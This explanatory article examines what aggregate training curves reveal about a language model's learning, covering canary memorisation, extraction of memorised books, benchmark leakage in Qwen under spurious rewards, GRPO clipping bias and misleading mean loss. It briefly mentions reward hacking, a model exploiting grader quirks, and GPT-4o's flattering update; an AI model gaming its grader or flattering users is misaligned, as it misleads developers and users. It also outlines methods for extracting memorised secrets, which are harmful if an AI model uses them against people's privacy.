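# What aggregate training metrics can and cannot reveal about what a model learned

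## What loss, KL and reward curves measure

Aggregate training metrics average over many tokens, examples or outputs to give a single value, which developers plot against the number of training steps as a language model trains. The usual ones are loss (how badly the model predicts a set of texts), KL divergence (how far one model's predictions lie from another's) and reward (the average score that an automatic grader gives the model's outputs). Developers use these curves to decide whether a run is working, when to stop it and what to change in the next one. What goes into each average determines whether the curves also reveal what the model has learned and whether that learning is useful or harmful.

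### Four kinds of training

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplied together along a text, these probabilities give the probability of the whole text, as the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to Nathan Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, sets out. For a text of three tokens a, b and c, that is

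$$p_\theta(a,b,c)=p_\theta(a)\cdot p_\theta(b\mid a)\cdot p_\theta(c\mid a,b)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model on a very large body of text and adjust the weights after each batch to raise the probability of the tokens that came next in the text. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text.

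Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, often prompts paired with example answers. The loss is calculated the same way, but developers can choose which tokens count toward it. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for an open-source training tool, describes a default for such paired data that computes the loss only on the answer tokens and uses the prompt as context.

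Reinforcement learning trains the model on a score instead of a target text. The model generates outputs, called rollouts, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be a reward model (a second network fitted to human preferences) or a program that checks the answer. In GRPO, the method that Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* implements, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The software subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so an answer becomes more likely only if its reward is above the group's mean.

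Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, usually a stronger model. The student can be fine-tuned on text the teacher writes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, presents this as a way to give the student feedback on every token, instead of one score per rollout as in reinforcement learning, and to give it in situations the student itself encounters.

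### Loss

Loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the target tokens:

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

T is the number of tokens included in the loss. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token that the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and one at 0.05 adds 3.0. A loss of 3.0 therefore means that the model typically gave the correct token about a one in twenty chance. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) interprets the gap between two models' losses as the number of extra nats per token that the worse model needs to encode the same text.

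Dashboards often show two loss curves. Training loss is computed on the examples used to update the model, and validation loss on held-out examples, usually of the same kind. Early in a run both tend to fall, since most of what helps the model predict one set also helps with the other. If training loss keeps falling while validation loss starts to rise, that is the classic sign of overfitting, in which the model fits peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to the held-out ones. The gap between the curves doesn't show which training examples are responsible.

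### KL divergence in two directions

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

KL divergence, $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q changes the result. If T is the target, such as a teacher, and S is the model in training, forward KL is $D_{KL}(T\,\|\,S)$, which weights each difference between them by the target's probabilities, and reverse KL is $D_{KL}(S\,\|\,T)$, which weights it by the model's own.

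Suppose the teacher gives two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each, and the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Forward KL is 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01), or 1.61 nats. Reverse KL is 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5), or 0.64 nats. If the student gives the second word zero probability, forward KL becomes infinite, while reverse KL rises only to 0.69. A student that minimises forward KL therefore has to keep some probability on everything the teacher might write, while one that minimises reverse KL can concentrate on a few outputs to which the teacher gives high probability. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) warns that reverse KL may make the student concentrate too much when the teacher is uncertain.

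Loss turns out to be forward KL in slight disguise. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, derives the relation for fine-tuning:

$$L=D_{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model})+H(\text{data})$$

The last term is the entropy of the data, the loss that even a perfect model would have. Nobody knows its exact value for natural text, so a loss of 2.7 alone doesn't show how much the model still has to learn.

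### Which KL, and the reward curve

A dashboard label that reads only "kl" can stand for two different quantities. KL to the starting model measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the model before this training, which the literature also calls the reference model. It begins at zero and rises as the model changes. Many reinforcement learning recipes subtract a multiple of it from the reward,

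$$r_{\text{total}}=r-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π is the distribution over outputs and β sets the price of drifting away. KL to the teacher measures how far a student's token probabilities still are from the teacher's. It begins at whatever the disagreement happens to be and should fall.

KL to the reference model and KL to the teacher are easy to confuse because nearly the same code computes them. Thinking Machines describe on-policy distillation as a one-line change to a reinforcement learning program with a KL penalty, in which the developer replaces the reference model with the teacher. A rising KL curve, which would have been normal drift before the swap, is a sign of trouble after it. Both quantities can also change during a single distillation run, as the student moves toward the teacher and away from its own starting point.

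Some runs have no drift curve. Hugging Face's GRPO tool logs KL to the starting model only if β, the weight on the KL penalty, is nonzero, and the default is zero. Lambert notes that two recent Chinese model families, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, were also trained without the penalty. Developers who want the curve may therefore have to add it themselves.

The reward curve plots the average grader score over training. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide, treats it as the first instrument for reinforcement learning, as loss is for fine-tuning. The guide adds that the reward curve takes more care to interpret than loss, since the grader only approximates what people want.

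### Faults that show up in the curves

These averages are good at detecting mechanical failures. Growing variance in the loss means the optimisation is becoming unstable, and a curve that flattens while loss is still high means the run has stalled. Von Csefalvay also divides the highest of the last ten logged losses by the mean of the earlier ones. A ratio above 2.0 is a reason to look for corrupt data, exploding gradients (updates that grow out of control) or memory faults. The guide uses divergence between validation and training loss as its sign of overfitting. The cut-offs are an engineer's rules of thumb, not backed by a controlled test, but averages work well here because the faults are large and affect the whole run.

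According to von Csefalvay, unbounded growth in KL to the starting model means runaway drift, a value near zero throughout means the penalty is so strong that the model barely updates, and a sudden spike often points to one odd batch. Lambert says a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. He also shows a healthy run, in which the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 trained by reinforcement learning for about a million episodes. Reward climbed, while KL rose and then fluctuated.

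Reinforcement learning can stall in a way that loss would not reveal. If all answers in a GRPO group earn the same reward, each reward equals the group's mean, and the prompt provides no training signal. Hugging Face's tool logs the fraction of samples for which this happens. In distillation, the student's divergence from the teacher can be misleading on its own, so Hugging Face's *Async Distillation* recommends also watching the student's entropy, the spread of its predictions. If both drop and the entropy collapses, the manual describes the student as "narrowing rather than learning".

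Loss may also measure general ability. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* speculates that most capabilities are monotonic functions of loss, meaning that they improve steadily as loss falls, and fits scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to a smooth curve of loss. If the speculation is right, a large drop in loss is decent evidence of a more capable model. But an exam score is also an average, so the fit is weak evidence about whether the model learned a particular fact, habit or secret.

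### Dilution, coverage and value

Take 10,000 training examples of equal length, and suppose that one of them goes from 3.0 nats per token to 0. The model can now reproduce that example with certainty. Mean loss has fallen by 3.0/10,000, or 0.0003 nats. Some idea of scale comes from *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which tracked Pythia 160M, a small open research model, on a fixed sample of text. Between training steps 5,000 and 10,000 its loss fell from 2.801 to 2.677, roughly 400 times as much. Nobody would find the memorised example on such a plot. (The condition of equal length matters because the average runs over tokens, and a long example weighs more than a short one.)

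KL dilutes rare changes in the same way. Suppose that on one prompt in 10,000, the model now always gives a response that the starting model would have given with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. KL to the starting model on that prompt is 10 nats, a drastic change, but it adds only 0.001 nats per response to the average over all prompts.

A flat average is also poor evidence that nothing changed, because even common changes can offset each other. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 256 rows of medical exam questions and compared its answers on four other tasks before and after, with 512 questions per task. On average, 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore rose by only 0.05 percentage points, although about one answer in fourteen had switched. Some of those switches may be on questions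 the model was already about equally likely to get right or wrong, so the figure probably overstates how much ability it gained and lost.

Loss can fall steadily while a particular skill gets worse. *Copying Before Suppression* tracked the Pythia model's accuracy on a test in which it must choose between two names to complete a sentence. As loss on the text sample fell from 3.734 at step 1,000 to 2.801 at step 5,000, accuracy on the test dropped below chance and then recovered. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) attribute the difficulty of seeing such changes to a loss metric that "collapses all variation into a single scalar".

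More decimal places would help with dilution but not with coverage, because a curve describes the model's behaviour only on the prompts that went into it. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents, the model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on a test of following instructions dropped from 85% to 45%. Loss on the documents contains no information about that drop, because the documents don't test instruction following. The team found the drop by running a separate evaluation, which they could do because they already suspected that training might harm this ability.

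In on-policy distillation, the student's own rollouts determine where it is compared with the teacher. The formula in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) averages the KL over the partial texts that the current student produces, with the teacher supplying target probabilities at those points. If a student behaves oddly only after a certain phrase, and that phrase appears in neither the training prompts nor anything the student writes, the KL to the teacher will not reflect the behavior, however long training runs.

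Neither loss nor KL measures whether a change is good. Loss falls when the model predicts its targets better, whether those are correct proofs or insults. KL to the starting model rises whether the model becomes more honest or less honest. The size of the KL may still correlate with side effects such as forgetting, but researchers have to establish this empirically because it doesn't follow from the definition.

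KL to the teacher measures how closely a student matches its teacher, so a low value doesn't guarantee a correct answer, even when the teacher is good at the task. Thinking Machines call reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always goes with behaviour that is desirable "from the teacher model's point of view". In their example, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The teacher's token scores penalise the phrases that lead to the mistake, but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the text before it.

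*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found a more extreme case. Between steps 10 and 20 of a distillation run, forward KL to the teacher became small while the teacher's own entropy on the student's text approached 12 nats, equivalent to a uniformly random choice among about 163,000 tokens. KL was small because both models' predictions were close to uniform, but on the KL curve alone, the student would have appeared to be catching up with its teacher.

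The reward curve shows the average score the grader gives the model's outputs. That average can rise because the model has learned the task or because it has learned to exploit a quirk in the grader (reward hacking), and the curve alone doesn't show which.

To find out which of them happened, someone has to read the traces. A trace is the full record of one model output, including its reasoning text and any tool calls, which are commands the model uses to operate other software. Developers can save a trace of every rollout. The reward curve for the OLMo-2 run reduced about a million episodes to a single line.

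A training metric fails to detect a problem only if its curve for the bad run looks like its curve for a comparable run that went right, so judging a documented failure requires both curves. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update that led its model GPT-4o to validate nearly anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics, but one can't tell from that alone how the same metrics would have looked for an update without the flattery.

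## Memorised secrets and leaked test questions

To compare a run that memorised something with a run that didn't, researchers need to know in advance what there was to memorise. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) planted the secret themselves. They added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to 5 megabytes of financial news, trained a small language model on the combined text and stopped training at the lowest validation loss. When they prompted the model with the sentence up to "078-", it completed the number.

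The digits don't help predict any other text, so a model that learned only general patterns would not have them. Carlini and colleagues call this unintended memorisation. The model had not simply stored the whole dataset, either. In a later test, the researchers rounded each of its roughly 600,000 weights to one of 256 values, so the weights could hold only about 0.6 megabytes. The news text takes up 1.7 megabytes even when compressed, yet they could still extract a planted number.

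### Exposure

The loss on a planted string is a poor measure of memorisation by itself. Any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a low loss, whether or not the phrase was in its training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare the planted string, which they call a canary, with all the strings they could have planted in its place. If R is the set of candidates, and the rank is the canary's position when the candidates are sorted from most to least probable under the model, then

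$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|R|-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

One canary was "The random number is 281265017". There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is 29.9. The trained model ranked the canary first, and log₂ of 1 is 0, so its exposure was 29.9 − 0 = 29.9, the maximum. At rank 1,000, its exposure would have been 19.9. At rank 500 million, halfway down the list, it would have been 1, the median for a string the model never saw. Each extra point halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model needs. The second-ranked number was 281265117, which differs by one digit, and the model gave it about a fifteenth of the canary's probability.

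High exposure doesn't mean that the model will blurt out the secret. After "The random number is", the most probable next digit was 0, although the canary starts with 2, so a person reading samples could easily have missed it. Carlini and colleagues wrote a search program that extends the most probable partial strings first. It recovered a fully memorised number in about 100,000 queries, against a billion for brute force. When they tried the search on models with different exposures, it always worked above 33 and never below 31. (These estimates can exceed the theoretical maximum because they extrapolate from a fitted curve.)

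### When the secret appears, and what the loss shows

Memorisation began early in a model trained on a tenth of the news data, with exposure at 3 after one epoch (a single pass through the data) and 8 after three. To see how memorisation related to overfitting, Carlini and colleagues cut the data to 5% so that the model would overfit quickly. Loss on held-out text reached its minimum at epoch 10 and then rose. Exposure also peaked at epoch 10, then fell slightly, though the canary stayed at rank 1. A developer who stopped training when held-out loss was lowest, the usual remedy for overfitting, would have kept the model when memorisation was greatest.

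Training loss would not have revealed the memorisation either. If a model goes from guessing the nine digits at random to predicting them with certainty, its total loss falls by 20.7 nats, or about 0.000004 nats per character over 5 million characters.

Comparing finished models reveals more than any single curve. Carlini and colleagues planted a canary five times in a 500-megabyte sample of Wikipedia and trained many models with different settings. Held-out performance and exposure were only weakly correlated (r = −0.32). The best-performing model had memorised the canary well enough for it to be extracted, while others with similar performance had memorised much less. On the news data, they also tried differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise. The best private model had a test loss of 1.26 and an exposure of 2.8,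 compared with 1.17 and 31.0 for the best ordinary model. A third model, trained without privacy and with a weaker optimiser, had a much worse loss of 1.86 but still reached an exposure of 9.5. Ranking these three models by loss therefore gives a different order from ranking them by how much they had memorised. Weight decay and dropout, two standard defences against overfitting, had no measurable effect on exposure.

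Models memorised naturally occurring secrets much as they did planted ones. Carlini and colleagues trained separate models on the emails of Enron employees who had sent credit card or social security numbers, and extracted three of the ten numbers they tested. Memorisation was weaker in Smart Compose, Google's commercial email-completion model, which trained on billions of word sequences. It showed no sign of memorising very rare canaries. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which made it about 1,000 times likelier than chance but was well short of what extraction requires. Memorisation seems to depend on how often a string recurs in training relative to everything else.

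Researchers still use the method. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) plants codes in fine-tuning data and applies the same formula, because ranking the candidates can reveal slight memorisation even when none of the generated text contains the code. It also fine-tunes a comparison model without the codes, to separate the codes' effect from that of fine-tuning itself.

### How much current models store

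The models in *The Secret Sharer* are tiny by today's standards. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of hundreds of transformers, the current type of language model, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the models on uniformly random data, which has no pattern to generalise from, so a model can do better than chance only by storing the data. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could store 5.4 billion bits, as much information as 180 million random nine-digit numbers. As Morris and colleagues enlarged the training sets, the models memorised more until they reached capacity, and then unintended memorisation fell as the models began to generalise.

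Other estimates are of similar size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts and gives a working range of 2 to 4. Developers often train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of the whole model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per parameter for such adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B and treats that as a lower bound.

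In one of the adapter experiments, loss also fell a long way without any measured memorisation. The paper counts a random sequence as memorised only to the extent that the model can encode it in fewer than 704 bits, where code length is the loss in bits added up over the sequence. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, with the largest dataset, training cut the code length of random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, even for sequences the adapter had never seen. The adapter had learned the overall statistics of the random tokens without bringing any training sequence below 704 bits. Loss therefore fell by a fifth with a memorisation score of zero, whereas memorising a complete secret in the news experiment would have changed loss by only a few millionths of a nat.

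*Memorization* (2025) tried to extract entire books from Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1. It reconstructed much of the text of many books, but only piece by piece, not by letting the model continue from its own output. It linked memorisation to a book's popularity, estimated from its number of ratings on Goodreads. Popular books probably have more copies in the training data, which would agree with the Smart Compose result.

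*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) moved a window along each book and measured how readily a model continued one passage with the exact words of the next. For some books, Llama 3 and later Llama models had memorised ten times as much as the researchers' worst-case estimate before the project, so they tried to rebuild a whole book from a single opening prompt, which they had not believed possible. The two measurements differ because a model that continues each passage correctly when prompted with the real text may still depart from the book when it has to continue from its own output.

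*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models on fourteen books. The output often matched at least part of the first chapter nearly word for word before it diverged. The paper treats what it extracted as a loose lower bound on memorisation, and doesn't rank the four models because each result depends on the book, prompt procedure and run. People outside the companies can't plant a canary in these models without access to the training data, so extraction is the main evidence available to them, though a failed extraction proves little.

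### Better mathematics from a coin toss

A memorised secret leaves the usual metrics unchanged. But when benchmark questions leak into the training data, memorising them raises the score that developers use to check whether the model has learned something. Experiments in 2025 on reinforcement learning for mathematics showed how badly this can mislead developers.

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. They kept the training questions the same and replaced the grader with progressively worse ones. They then tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, on which it had scored 49.4% before training.

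| Grader | What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the commonest of 64 earlier answers by the model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | Matching an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting anything at all in an answer box | 13.8 |

The coin-toss reward did not depend on what the model wrote, so its curve must have stayed near 0.5 throughout training, yet accuracy on the benchmark rose by 21.4 points. Changing the probability of a reward to 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 still gave gains of 15 to 20 points. Only a reward that was always zero left the model unchanged, because GRPO compares rewards within each group and identical rewards produce no update.

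The effect did not carry over to other model families. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, stayed roughly flat under the spurious rewards and gained substantially only from correct ones. Llama models improved little or got worse. Within the Qwen family, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took about 100 steps to benefit from random rewards, compared with fewer than 50 for the 7B model. Shao and colleagues warn that many new training methods had been tested mainly on Qwen, where almost any reward seemed to work.

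Part of the gain from random rewards comes from a low starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that replacing Qwen's default prompt with meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained 7B model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without updating the weights. Random rewards raised it by 21.4. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise papers in this field, including *Spurious Rewards*, for using starting scores that differ from official or standardised ones. If a model can already solve a problem but does badly with the prompt in use, training may only teach it to cope with the prompt. This could account for most of the 21.4 points, but it doesn't explain why random rewards would bring out an ability the model already had.

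### What the answers contained

Shao and colleagues found their first clue by reading the answers. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program in 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500, then wrote down what the program would have printed, although it could not run code. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote code for the distance formula, gave the output as 10.816653826391969 and correctly answered 3√13.

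Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time. For answers without code, the paper gives 28.0% in the introduction and 35.0% in a table, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%, and to as much as 95.6% with the coin toss. If each style's accuracy had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score to between 59% and 60%, which is about half of the observed gain. So the switch to code probably matters, but it can't account for the whole gain unless the questions that the model switched to answering with code were unusually easy to solve that way.

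Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without training, while the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. Training with a reward only for the word "python" also improved the Qwen mathematics models. When the researchers withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the format reward no longer helped, but the incorrect-answer reward still worked as well as before on MATH-500. Some of the improvement therefore had another source, possibly that the trained model repeats itself less.

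Using code isn't a sign of good reasoning in general. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B, wrote Python in 98.0% of its answers, but it was right 21.0% of the time with Python and 40.0% without. For Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose counterpart of the mathematics model, almost all of the average gain came from questions where training made it stop using code. The accuracy curve rises for both models, even though Qwen2.5-7B came to use less code and the mathematics model more.

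With correct rewards, the mathematics model's use of code rose sharply at first, as it did with the spurious rewards, then declined while the model got better at solving problems in words. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that correct rewards taught the model something new. Seeing the difference requires counting how many answers contain code at each stage of training.

### Finishing the question before answering it

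Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data had included benchmark questions. To check, they asked models to complete truncated questions from the benchmarks. One prompt ended after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing words, "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B generated a different question.

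The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of the question exactly when it was given the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newly released set of problems, Qwen's figure was 2.0%. General skill at mathematics doesn't explain how a model reconstructs the wording of a question, and that skill would not disappear on new questions. These results are strong evidence that MATH-500, or something very close to it, was in Qwen's training data.

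The benefits of random rewards follow the same pattern. AIME is a yearly American competition, and its 2025 questions are newer than the training data of every model that Shao and colleagues tested. On AIME 2024, the coin-toss reward added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. On AIME 2025, every reward other than the correct one had an effect between a loss of 0.4 points and a gain of 4.5. AIME 2024 and 2025 have 30 questions each in these tests, so one question is worth 3.3 points and small differences mean little.

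Wu and colleagues then made RandomCalculation, a benchmark that could not have leaked. It contains automatically generated arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, built from numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 5-step problems and 700 10-step problems, holding back 300 of each. Because exact matches to long decimals are rare, correct rewards gave partial credit for close answers. With those rewards, performance improved steadily and rose above the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable. Any gains on the 5-step problems were small, and they faded on the 10-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones made performance collapse.

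Wu and colleagues found that training with random rewards changed the model's answers less on MATH-500, where it had helped most, than on RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic problems. The overlap between old and new answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on RandomCalculation. The token-level KL divergence from the starting model was also lower on MATH-500. They interpret this as the model retrieving stored answers, but the same pattern would also be expected if the model were more certain, and so more consistent, on familiar problems. Under either explanation, the score rose sharply while the KL divergence from the starting model stayed small.

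### Leakage, habits and a bias in the algorithm

There are three proposed explanations: Qwen recalls leaked questions, training strengthens useful habits such as writing code, or the training algorithm has a bias. These explanations can overlap, because the proposed bias works by strengthening whatever the model already tends to do.

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. For each token, it compares the new probability with the probability when the batch was generated, and a rule called clipping discourages large changes, often those of more than 20% in either direction. If a coin toss decides the reward, the pushes up and down cancel out on average while the probability stays within those limits. Outside them, clipping removes the pushes that would move the probability further away and keeps those that bring it back.

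Wu and colleagues use two tokens to illustrate what happens next. One starts at a probability of 0.5, so its limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and it can cross either. The other starts at 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the token can cross only the lower limit and is only pushed back up. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become even more likely, although the reward contains no information.

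When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, and the share of answers with code stopped rising in the runs they plotted. The comparison is noisy, however, because some unclipped runs improved or got worse by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, in June 2025. In the February 2026 revision, they present the clipping bias as the explanation and code as one example of a habit it can amplify.

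It is less clear what the clipping bias amplified in Qwen. Wu and colleagues accept that the bias exists but think it brought out memorised answers. Shao and colleagues had noticed that Qwen still answered correctly after they changed the numbers in benchmark problems, which it could not have done from memorised answers alone. When they retold the problems as a different story, the model stopped writing code. Lambert, a co-author of the Shao paper, suggests in his Interconnects newsletter article *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that Qwen may have trained on the test questions with different numbers in them. If so, it learned a method along with the leaked wording, and both the leakage and the habit of writing code would come from the same training data.

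The arithmetic experiment doesn't separate them either. Wu and colleagues say it rules out mathematical ability as the cause, but RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. They report typical token probabilities of around 0.5 on the 10-step problems, and clipping has little to amplify at that level. Random rewards should therefore fail on any task where the model is this unsure, whether or not the questions have leaked. A better test would use fresh competition problems that the model answers as confidently as the old ones, or two copies of a model that differ only in whether their pretraining data included the benchmark.

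Later work has narrowed the possible explanations but has not established which is right. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., first published in December 2025) found that clipping under spurious rewards makes outputs more confident, but that greater confidence alone does not improve performance. It also argues that spurious rewards can help when no test questions have leaked, but notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledged possible contamination, since the training and validation parts of the MATH dataset are so similar. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to memorisation shortcuts that reinforcement learning activates inside the network.

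*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards, using strings of random tokens in place of questions. One run included an instruction to solve the math problem, and another did not. The outcomes differed sharply, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Since the prompts contained no questions, the model can't have practised leaked ones during training, and the instruction must have triggered some general way of working. That favours habits as part of the explanation, though leaked answers could still raise a score at test time.

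*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 survey of research on faulty graders, still considers the question open. It reports an objection to the clipping account, which is that the bias is too small to carry a signal and that some non-Qwen models also improve. This would suggest that the gains depend on the strength of the starting model. The survey notes that the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so their results aren't directly comparable. The studies agree that benchmarks older than the model can make almost any reward look useful.

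Developers can use the same remedy whichever explanation is correct. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* (2026) recommends including a run with spurious rewards as a control. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, that control reduces the apparent contribution of correct answers from 29.1 points to 7.7.

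## Facts and skills that average loss hides

Mean loss can hide useful learning as well as memorised secrets, and it can rise while a model keeps nearly everything it has learned. Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *When Mean CE Fails*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 120 facts about invented entities. They wrote each fact as 30 differently worded question-and-answer pairs, trained a LoRA adapter on 20 pairs per fact for 12 epochs, and kept the other 10 for testing. The 1,200 held-out pairs therefore covered the training facts in new wording.

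| | Epoch 4 | Epoch 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.216 | 0.346 |
| Median loss | 0.00094 | 0.00010 |
| 95th percentile of loss | 1.014 | 1.491 |
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 84.8% |

Accuracy dropped by only 2.9 percentage points even though held-out loss rose 60%, an increase that looks like serious overfitting. The median probability the model gave the answer token was above 99.9% at both measurements.

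### How a few tokens raise the mean

Suppose a model predicts ten answer tokens, giving nine of them a probability of about 0.90 and the tenth 0.14. The losses are 0.1 nats on each of the nine and 2 nats on the tenth, so the mean is 0.29 and the median 0.1. After more training, the model gives the nine tokens 0.99 and the tenth 0.0025. The median falls to 0.01, but the loss on the tenth token rises to 6 nats and the mean roughly doubles to 0.61. The model's first choice is still right for the same nine tokens. The mean rose because the loss on a single token has no upper limit, whereas improving the other nine could reduce the total by at most 0.9 nats, since loss can't go below zero.

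In the Qwen experiment, most of the 20 test pairs with the highest loss at epoch 12 were fill-in-the-blank prompts. One was "Complete: Above Nimbusglade floats", followed by a blank, and the expected answer was "Skyhold". The model was more likely to write a question mark. It correctly answered differently worded questions about the same facts, so it had not forgotten them.

Over the 12 epochs, the share of wrong answers correlated more strongly with median loss (0.84) than with mean loss (0.27). Much of the correlation with median loss probably comes from the first few epochs, when errors and median loss both fell quickly. After epoch 4, median loss kept falling while accuracy slipped. A developer who saved the checkpoint with the lowest median loss would have chosen epoch 12, while one who used mean loss would have chosen epoch 4, which was also the most accurate. Mean loss rose after epoch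 4 as the model got worse, but the rise greatly overstated the decline.

Loss and benchmark scores can also diverge in pretraining. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that ordinary next-token models kept improving on benchmarks after their validation loss had begun to rise. To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a model only has to give the right option a lower loss than the wrong ones. If the loss on the right option rises from 2.0 to 2.5 nats and the loss on the closest wrong option rises from 2.2 to 3.5, the model predicts both texts less well but favors the right one by 1.0 nats instead of 0.2.

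### Worse loss, better stories

Guo and colleagues also produced the split deliberately, using distillation. Their teacher was a 34-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and every student had the same size and design. Top-K distillation keeps only the teacher's K most probable next tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and trains the student to match them. The student gets no information about how the teacher ranked the other tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 then graded 200 story continuations from each model on a scale of 1 to 5.

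| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 2.01 |
| Student, full vocabulary | 1.489 | 0.632 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 2.06 |

The student with the worst mean loss wrote the best stories. It predicted ordinary words better than the other students did, but rare words much worse. Its loss was above 10 nats on 2.9% of the tokens in the validation stories, which contributed at least 0.29 nats to its mean loss. The teacher's loss was above 10 nats on 0.4% of the tokens.

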